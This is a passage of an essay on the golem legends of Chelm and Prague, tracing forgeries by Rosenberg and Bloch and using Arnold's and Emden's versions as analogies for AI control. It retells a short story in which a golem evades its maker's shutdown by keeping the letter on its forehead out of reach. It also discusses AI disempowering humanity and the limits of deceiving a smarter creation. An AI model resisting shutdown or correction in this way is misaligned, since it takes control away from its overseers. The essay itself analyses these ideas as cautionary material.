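Rosenberg presented all this as the work of the Maharal's son-in-law, Isaac Katz, taken from a manuscript in the "Royal Library in Metz". Leiman (2004), in *The Adventure of the Maharal of Prague in London*, found that the library never existed. In Rosenberg's book, Emperor Rudolf II receives the Maharal in 1573, but Maximilian II was still emperor then, and the real audience took place in 1592. The book also describes a thirty-day debate between the Maharal and a Cardinal Johann Sylvester, who appears in no list of Prague's clergy. In 1913 Rosenberg published another supposed manuscript from Metz, whose plot and character names he took from a story by Arthur Conan Doyle.

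There is also no evidence that the Maharal stopped a blood libel. The accusations Rosenberg's readers knew were recent. Scholem's article dates Rosenberg's book to after the blood libels of the 1890s and calls the golem's part in fighting them "entirely a modern literary invention."

Leiman defends Rosenberg against the charge of fraud. A booklet for Rosenberg's seventieth-birthday celebration in Montreal in 1931 includes a biography that lists the book under folk literature, and Rosenberg must have written the biography or helped with it. But the booklet appeared twenty-two years after he had put Katz's name on the book. Leviant supposes that Rosenberg hid his authorship because his Orthodox community looked down on fiction, and that the name of a relative of the Maharal sold more copies than an unknown rabbi's would have. Rosenberg also named the Metz library as the source of a Passover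 text that set out the Maharal's ritual practices, which observant readers might well have followed.

### Did Grimm's golem inspire *Frankenstein*?

Some writers have suggested that Elijah's golem also influenced Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), through Grimm's notice. Culture.pl cites her preface, which says that she and her friends amused themselves in 1816 with "some German stories of ghosts". The dates are consistent with this, and both stories concern an artificial man who harms his maker. But Shelley does not mention a golem, and nothing shows that Grimm's notice was among the stories she read.

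Influence in the other direction, from *Frankenstein* to the golem story, is easier to support, at least for one author. Gelbin finds obvious references to the novel in another of Weisel's tales, in which the philosopher Maimonides kills a student, reassembles him in a laboratory and watches him grow into a horror. Weisel therefore probably knew the novel when he wrote about the golem, but this doesn't show that the novel gave rise to the Prague legend.

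### Bloch's book and the attic in Chelm

The story of Elijah's golem continued to circulate after the Maharal was also said to have made one. According to the Jewish Museum Berlin, the Chelm story was just as popular as the Prague one in the nineteenth century. It later got its own book, *Israel der Gotteskämpfer* (Bloch, 1920), whose subtitle lists "the Ba'al Shem of Chelm and his golem" and an East European Jewish book of legends.

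Chajim Bloch is an unreliable source for what people in Chelm said. Gelbin writes that he plagiarised his Prague golem stories from Rosenberg and, like Rosenberg, passed them off as folktales. The Seforim Blog's *More on Chaim Bloch* (2010) shows that he forged a letter by Theodor Herzl, the founder of political Zionism, and gave scholars invented extracts from a diary. His 1923 collection of Hasidic letters includes one in which the Maharal supposedly discusses making the golem, and Kedem Auctions' *Collection of Original Letters by Ba'al Shem Tov, Chaim Bloch* notes that many consider the whole book a forgery. Leiman describes a letter of this kind, dated 1583, as a notorious fake based on Rosenberg's book. Some of Bloch's Chelm legends may be genuine, but a detail that only he reports is not good evidence of local tradition.

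According to Culture.pl, Chelm also had a legend that the golem's remains lay in the locked attic of its Old Synagogue. Culture.pl gives no date for the legend, and people told similar stories about synagogues in Prague, Posen and Vilna, so Chelm may have borrowed the motif. An early Prague version in Posen Library's *Ancestral Tales and Legends* describes a trunk-like piece of clay under the Altneuschul's roof, left there because people feared misfortune for the workers.

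The attic in Prague survived, so people could inspect it. Rabbi Yosef Yitzchok Schneersohn, later leader of the Lubavitch Hasidim, went up in the early twentieth century. By one account he would not say what he had found, but his daughter remembered him describing the covered form of a man. No trace of a golem turned up during the renovation of 1883 or a film crew's visit in 1984. Nobody can search the attic in Chelm, because the Germans destroyed the Old Synagogue in 1940 and 1941.

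## What does the story warn of, and how has it been applied to AI?

### Why the golem grows

Arnold wrote that golems grow every day but did not explain why, and neither did Emden in *She'elat Ya'avetz*. Modern readers have looked for the cause in the earth the rabbi shaped, or in the Name that brought it to life.

Gershom Scholem traced the golem's danger to the earth it is made from. In his Jewish Virtual Library article, he writes that the golem of the later legends "develops dangerous natural powers" and that its growth brings in a new theme, "the unrestrained power of the elements". He also mentions a midrash in which Adam, while still a golem, sees all the generations to come, as if the earth in him had a hidden power of its own. On this view, knowing how to combine letters does not give Elijah control over the clay.

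The midrash in which Adam, as a golem, fills the world seems to suggest the same thing, but there God makes Adam that size from the start. In the version on Intertextual Bible, the rabbis derive his east-west extent from the psalmist's "back and front", because the Hebrew word for "front" can also mean "east", and his north-south extent from a verse in Deuteronomy about the ends of the heavens. The midrash might explain why a giant golem seemed natural to Jewish storytellers, but not why Arnold's golem starts out very small.

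Dauber argues that nobody can make a golem without the divine Name, and that "you can't use the Divine name without loss of control", because the Name was never under human control. He compares the golem's growth to "too much computing power", as when someone wires a modern motherboard into an old Macintosh, which may run for a while before it blows up. He considers the scratch on Elijah's face essential because it shows the destruction reaching the maker himself.

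Dauber's explanation fits one version of the legend well but not golem-making in general. In the parchment version he quotes (and wrongly credits to Ashkenazi), the golem grows because of the Name. But the Polish kabbalist's golem wore *emet* at its neck and worked for a long time without growing, and Kohn's Prague golem had the Name in its mouth and never changed size. Elijah ends his golem by removing the Name, which he could hardly do if using it always meant losing control.

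Both explanations differ from the medieval warnings about the rite. Abulafia feared that a mispronounced letter would injure the person reciting it. Elijah makes no such mistake, and his golem becomes dangerous after the rite has worked.

In Arnold's letter, Elias only wants the housework done, and he differs from the other golem-makers only in that he waits. New World Encyclopedia treats the boots episode as an example of hubris and compares it to *Frankenstein*, but that reading better suits a man who wants to rival God.

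### How the stop fails

The method for deactivating Arnold's golem is simple and always works. At first the golem is so small that anyone in the household could rub out the aleph, but nobody has a reason to. It changes little from one day to the next. As it grows, it presumably becomes both more useful and more frightening, which strengthens the reasons to keep it as well as the reasons to destroy it.

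As the golem grows, the letter on its forehead rises until Elias can no longer reach it. The golem still obeys him, and erasing the letter would still work, but he can reach it again only by giving the order about the boots.

Arnold gives no measurements, but a rough calculation shows how waiting becomes more dangerous as the golem grows. The figures are illustrative and come from none of the old texts. A man-shaped body of clay 1.8 metres tall weighs roughly 125 kg, and if its proportions stay the same, its weight increases with the cube of its height. At half that height it would weigh about 16 kg, light enough for a man to catch, and at twice that height it would weigh 125 × 2³ = 1,000 kg.

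A man of ordinary height can reach about 2.1 metres off the ground. The golem's forehead would pass that height when the golem was about 2.25 metres tall and weighed nearly 250 kg. Its collapse would therefore have become dangerous to its maker well before the letter on its forehead was out of his reach.

Elias could have kept the clay from falling on him by telling the golem to lie down, or by moving off the bench. Since the golem obeys him to the end, the danger in this version comes entirely from its size and his delay. He may well have put off erasing the letter because the golem was useful, but Arnold does not say so.

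In Emden's version, Elijah acts sooner and is only scarred. Together, the two versions suggest that stopping the golem early reduces the harm, but neither Arnold nor Emden draws that lesson.

Byron Sherwin, a rabbi who applied the golem legend to biotechnology in *Golems Among Us* (2004), thought that a golem-maker's wisdom lay in "knowing when to stop". He thought makers should stop creating when their creations threatened to harm them or ran amok. Charles Rubin, writing in The New Atlantis (*The Golem and the Limits of Artifice*), replies that wisdom would ideally include stopping well before then. Sherwin was thinking mainly of the Maharal of Prague. The story of Elias of Chelm illustrates Rubin's point better than any Prague story, because by the time a golem is obviously a threat, it may be too late to erase the letter safely.

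### From clay to computers

Writers who compare the golem to machines usually mean the one from Prague. Karel Čapek, the Czech author whose play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", made the comparison early. Gelbin quotes his remark that "the Robot is the Golem made flesh by mass production". His robots revolt and kill their masters, but Elijah's golem does not do this in any early account.

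The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he calls the machine "the modern counterpart of the Golem of the Rabbi of Prague". He does not discuss Chelm, and Rubin points out that even the Prague golem has a "minuscule part" in the book apart from the title. Wiener took most of his examples from other tales of magic.

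One of Wiener's examples is W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw". A couple wish on a magic paw for £200 and receive it as compensation when their son dies in a factory accident. Wiener argued that magic grants what people ask for rather than what they should have asked for, and he expected learning machines to be just as literal. A machine programmed to win a war game would pursue victory even if its own side were exterminated, unless the definition of victory included survival.

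The failure in Chelm is different, because the golem does what Elias wants as well as what he says. Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", another of Wiener's examples, is a little closer to the Chelm story. The apprentice sets a broom to fetch water and then cannot remember the words that stop it, whereas Elias remembers how to stop his servant but cannot reach the letter. According to Gelbin, Jewish authors of the 1840s were the first to propose that the golem had inspired Goethe, and the poem became a model for later golem stories.

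Two other arguments in Wiener's book fit Chelm better, though he did not apply them to it. He writes that people usually get what they want through feedback, because they compare each intermediate result with what they expected and can turn back before it is too late. The danger increases when nobody can inspect a process until it has finished. He also would not have wanted to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle for taking over. Elias could see the golem getting taller every day, and for a long time he could have stopped it. He did not act on what he saw, so better information alone would not have saved him.

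Wiener's other argument concerns "failsafe" devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly. For example, a pump that breaks down should empty itself of water rather than explode. He considered this a good technique against dangers that designers understood, but of very little value against those they had not recognised. Erasing the aleph is only partly a failsafe, because it deals with the growth that everyone in Arnold's account expects, but Elias does not foresee that the golem will become a falling mass of clay.

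In the same period, Scholem also made the comparison more cheerfully. After the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, Israel, replaced its first computer, WEIZAC, he suggested that Chaim Pekeris, who had led the WEIZAC project, call the new one "Golem Aleph". Pekeris agreed on condition that Scholem come and explain the name, which he did on 17 June 1965. The National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot* describes the speech.

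Scholem compared the computer with the golem of Prague. The kabbalists had needed twenty-two letters, and he thought they would have been glad to learn that the computer needed only 0 and 1. The name of God had powered the golem, while electricity powered the computer. He doubted that the golem could correct its mistakes, but said the computer could in some ways learn and improve itself. He also observed that the golem had grown, while computers would shrink. He ended by telling the computer and its creator to "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world".

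Scholem credited the growth to the Prague golem, but his own encyclopaedia article places the first stories of that kind in the legends about Elijah. He was right that individual computers, unlike the golem, got smaller. But the growth of Elijah's golem matters because it makes the golem stronger, and computers became more powerful as they shrank. Dauber's comparison of the golem's growth to that of computing power therefore works better. He is also unusual in starting from the Chelm legend.

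Dauber is less reliable on deactivation. He writes that the stories "tend to agree" on erasing the aleph from *emet*, after which the golem must obey its rewritten code. But in the Chelm passage he has just quoted, Elijah tears off a parchment. The difference matters a little for the analogy, because tearing off the parchment removes what powers the golem rather than changing an instruction, as erasing the aleph does.

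Recent articles about AI mostly refer to the Prague golem, or to no particular golem. Atlanta Jewish Times' *Is Artificial Intelligence the New 'Golem'?* uses the Prague golem to explain the alignment problem (the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend) and asks whether people could turn such systems off, as the Maharal did with his golem. Aish's *AI and the Golem* compares the golem's literal obedience to a thought experiment in which an AI, told to make as many paperclips as possible, tries to turn the whole planet into them. It concludes that Jewish folklore described the danger centuries before anyone spoke of AI. This is only partly true of the Chelm legend, because the early accounts describe a servant that becomes too powerful, but not one that takes an order too literally.

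A recent short story written with AI alignment in mind returns to Chelm, though its author had to add a good deal to the legend. The golem protects the town from raiders. The rabbi used to remove the Name every Friday, but he stops so that the golem can guard the town on the Sabbath too. The sentinels leave their posts. Then one child pushes another near a well, and the golem kills the child who pushed, just as it killed the raiders. The rabbi reviews his orders and finds that the golem has followed them all.

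After that he tries the old tricks. When he asks the golem to pick up a book, it reaches down with its head held high, and when he tells it to take off his boots, it kneels with its back to him. He finally gets it to kneel within reach by promising it a blessing. He then erases the letter and dies under the mud.

The weekly removal of the Name comes from the Prague tradition, and the ending comes from Arnold. The early accounts of Elijah's golem contain nothing like the murdered child, the orders followed literally or the forehead deliberately kept out of reach. These three parts of the story most resemble current worries about AI.

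### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

The old legend does fit some of those worries. The golem grows more powerful in small steps, its maker intervenes late, and the intervention succeeds but hurts him. The golem doesn't need malice or a mind for this to happen, so the comparison works even for people who doubt that AI systems have intentions.

The story is a weaker analogy for the fear that an AI might resist its makers on purpose. Rosen, in *Autonomy, Automatons, Golems, and Dybbuks*, quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's warning that powerful systems might end up "deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity". Elijah's golem has no goals of its own in any of the early versions. The closest it comes to resistance is the injury in *She'elat Ya'avetz*, which may have been an accident. The golem that Ben Sira and Jeremiah made does have views of its own, but it wants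 its makers to unmake it.

In the boots episode, the rabbi deceives the golem, and his trick works because the golem has grown stronger without understanding more. A golem that had also become cleverer might have asked why he suddenly wanted his boots off, as the short story's author evidently saw. Scholem praised the Rehovot computer for its ability to learn, but that ability would make Elias's trick least dependable. People who take comfort from the trick assume that makers will always be better at deceiving than the things they make.

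Elias can also stop whenever he likes. He has one golem, it does not copy itself, and no rival rabbi will gain an advantage if he turns it back to clay. AI developers, by contrast, are "locked in an out-of-control race", according to an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, which Rosen also quotes. The legend can illustrate one maker's delay, but it doesn't show how several competing makers could agree to stop. Čapek's mass-produced golems illustrate the problem of copies better than Elias's single servant does.

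Rubin thinks modern readers like the golem because, unlike Frankenstein's monster, it is "eventually tamed". These readers conclude that technology is dangerous but useful, and that it will not necessarily escape control. Rubin also stresses that stories about keeping a golem under control are very rare in the older material. Arnold's version gives the readers' optimism weak support, because Elias tames the golem but does not survive.

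Evolve's *ChatGPT Is the Opposite of the Golem* raises a further difficulty by pointing out that the Prague golem could think, plan and act but not speak, whereas large language models, the systems behind chatbots, answer questions. Arnold's golem is also mute, though it understands orders. This is a fair objection to comparing the golem with a program that only talks. It is weaker when people give such a program tasks to carry out, as they now often do, because the program then acts as the golem did and can also speak.

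### Should people use the golem at all?

In *AI, Golem and Not-So-Silly Questions* (The Jewish Link, 2025), Rabbi Gil Student complains that Jewish discussion of AI begins, and often ends, with the golem's status in Jewish law. Jewish Journal similarly says that Ashkenazi's question about the minyan now turns up in "countless discussions" of AI and Judaism. Student finds Ashkenazi's reasoning "hardly rigorous" because it rests on narrative passages of the Talmud that readers need not take literally.

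Student then partly answers his own complaint by arguing that strange cases help people think about beings that fit no legal category. He cites Isaiah Horowitz, a seventeenth-century rabbi, who defended Joseph's brothers against a charge of misconduct by suggesting that the animals and girls involved had been created through Kabbalah. Taken as a general rule, this would make it moral to assault a lifelike robot, which Student thinks cannot be right. He suggests that rational laws, such as those against murder and theft, might bind a golem or an AI without any command, and that people would likewise have to refrain from harming it. He concludes that the analogy is "incomplete" but helps people ask the right questions.

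Those questions concern how people and artificial beings should treat each other, not how to stop a servant that keeps growing. Ashkenazi's responsum mentions Elijah's golem but leaves out its growth, so writers who start from it can easily miss the part of the legend most relevant to control. Other Jewish sources have also been applied to AI. Rosen describes an opinion that Michael Vigoda of Israel's Ministry of Justice wrote when the country's patent office had to decide whether a machine could own an invention. Vigoda compared AI to fruit, pigeons, honey, fish, servants and interest on money, and concluded that its human creator owned whatever it produced.

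Rosen himself adds the dybbuk, a spirit that possesses a human body. In his reading, stories of dybbuks let communities bring forbidden desires into the open and then expel them, so the dybbuk reflects the people around it. That suits a chatbot, which, unlike a clay servant, is trained on human writing and can give users back their own prejudices in an unexpected form. Rosen still uses the golem alongside the dybbuk, and his book *Like Silicon from Clay* adds a third figure, the maggid, as Aish's *Judaism & AI* (2025) reports. Herman's *Review of "Like Silicon from Clay" by Michael Rosen* describes the maggid as an angelic spirit.

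The dybbuk is the better comparison for what AI systems absorb from people, while the golem of Chelm better fits power that increases until stopping it becomes dangerous. Rosen uses the Maharal's golem, which he presents as a fundamentally good servant that depends on its creator and is always under human control. The golem of Chelm fits that account poorly, because it also depends on its creator, Elijah, yet grows beyond his reach.

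The motif's anti-Jewish history is a more serious objection. Brenz and Schudt had treated golems as evidence of Jewish sorcery. The German Romantic Achim von Arnim later put a female golem into his novella *Isabella of Egypt* (1812). Her maker is a greedy Polish Jew, and she resembles him in character. Arnim also belonged to a dining club that barred Jews and converts from Judaism. Gelbin argues that Romantic writers used the golem to project their own anxieties about industrial production onto Jews. If she is right, the golem became a symbol of dangerous technology partly because these writers already regarded Jews as alien and dangerous.

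Jewish writers have repeatedly reclaimed the figure, and Gelbin sees Scholem's naming of the computer as a clear attempt to do so. Emden also told the story without hostile purpose, about an ancestor he revered. But anyone who uses the boots and the fatal collapse takes them from Arnold, along with his claim that Polish Jews customarily made such servants. Emden's version includes the growth, the fear and the injury but not that claim.
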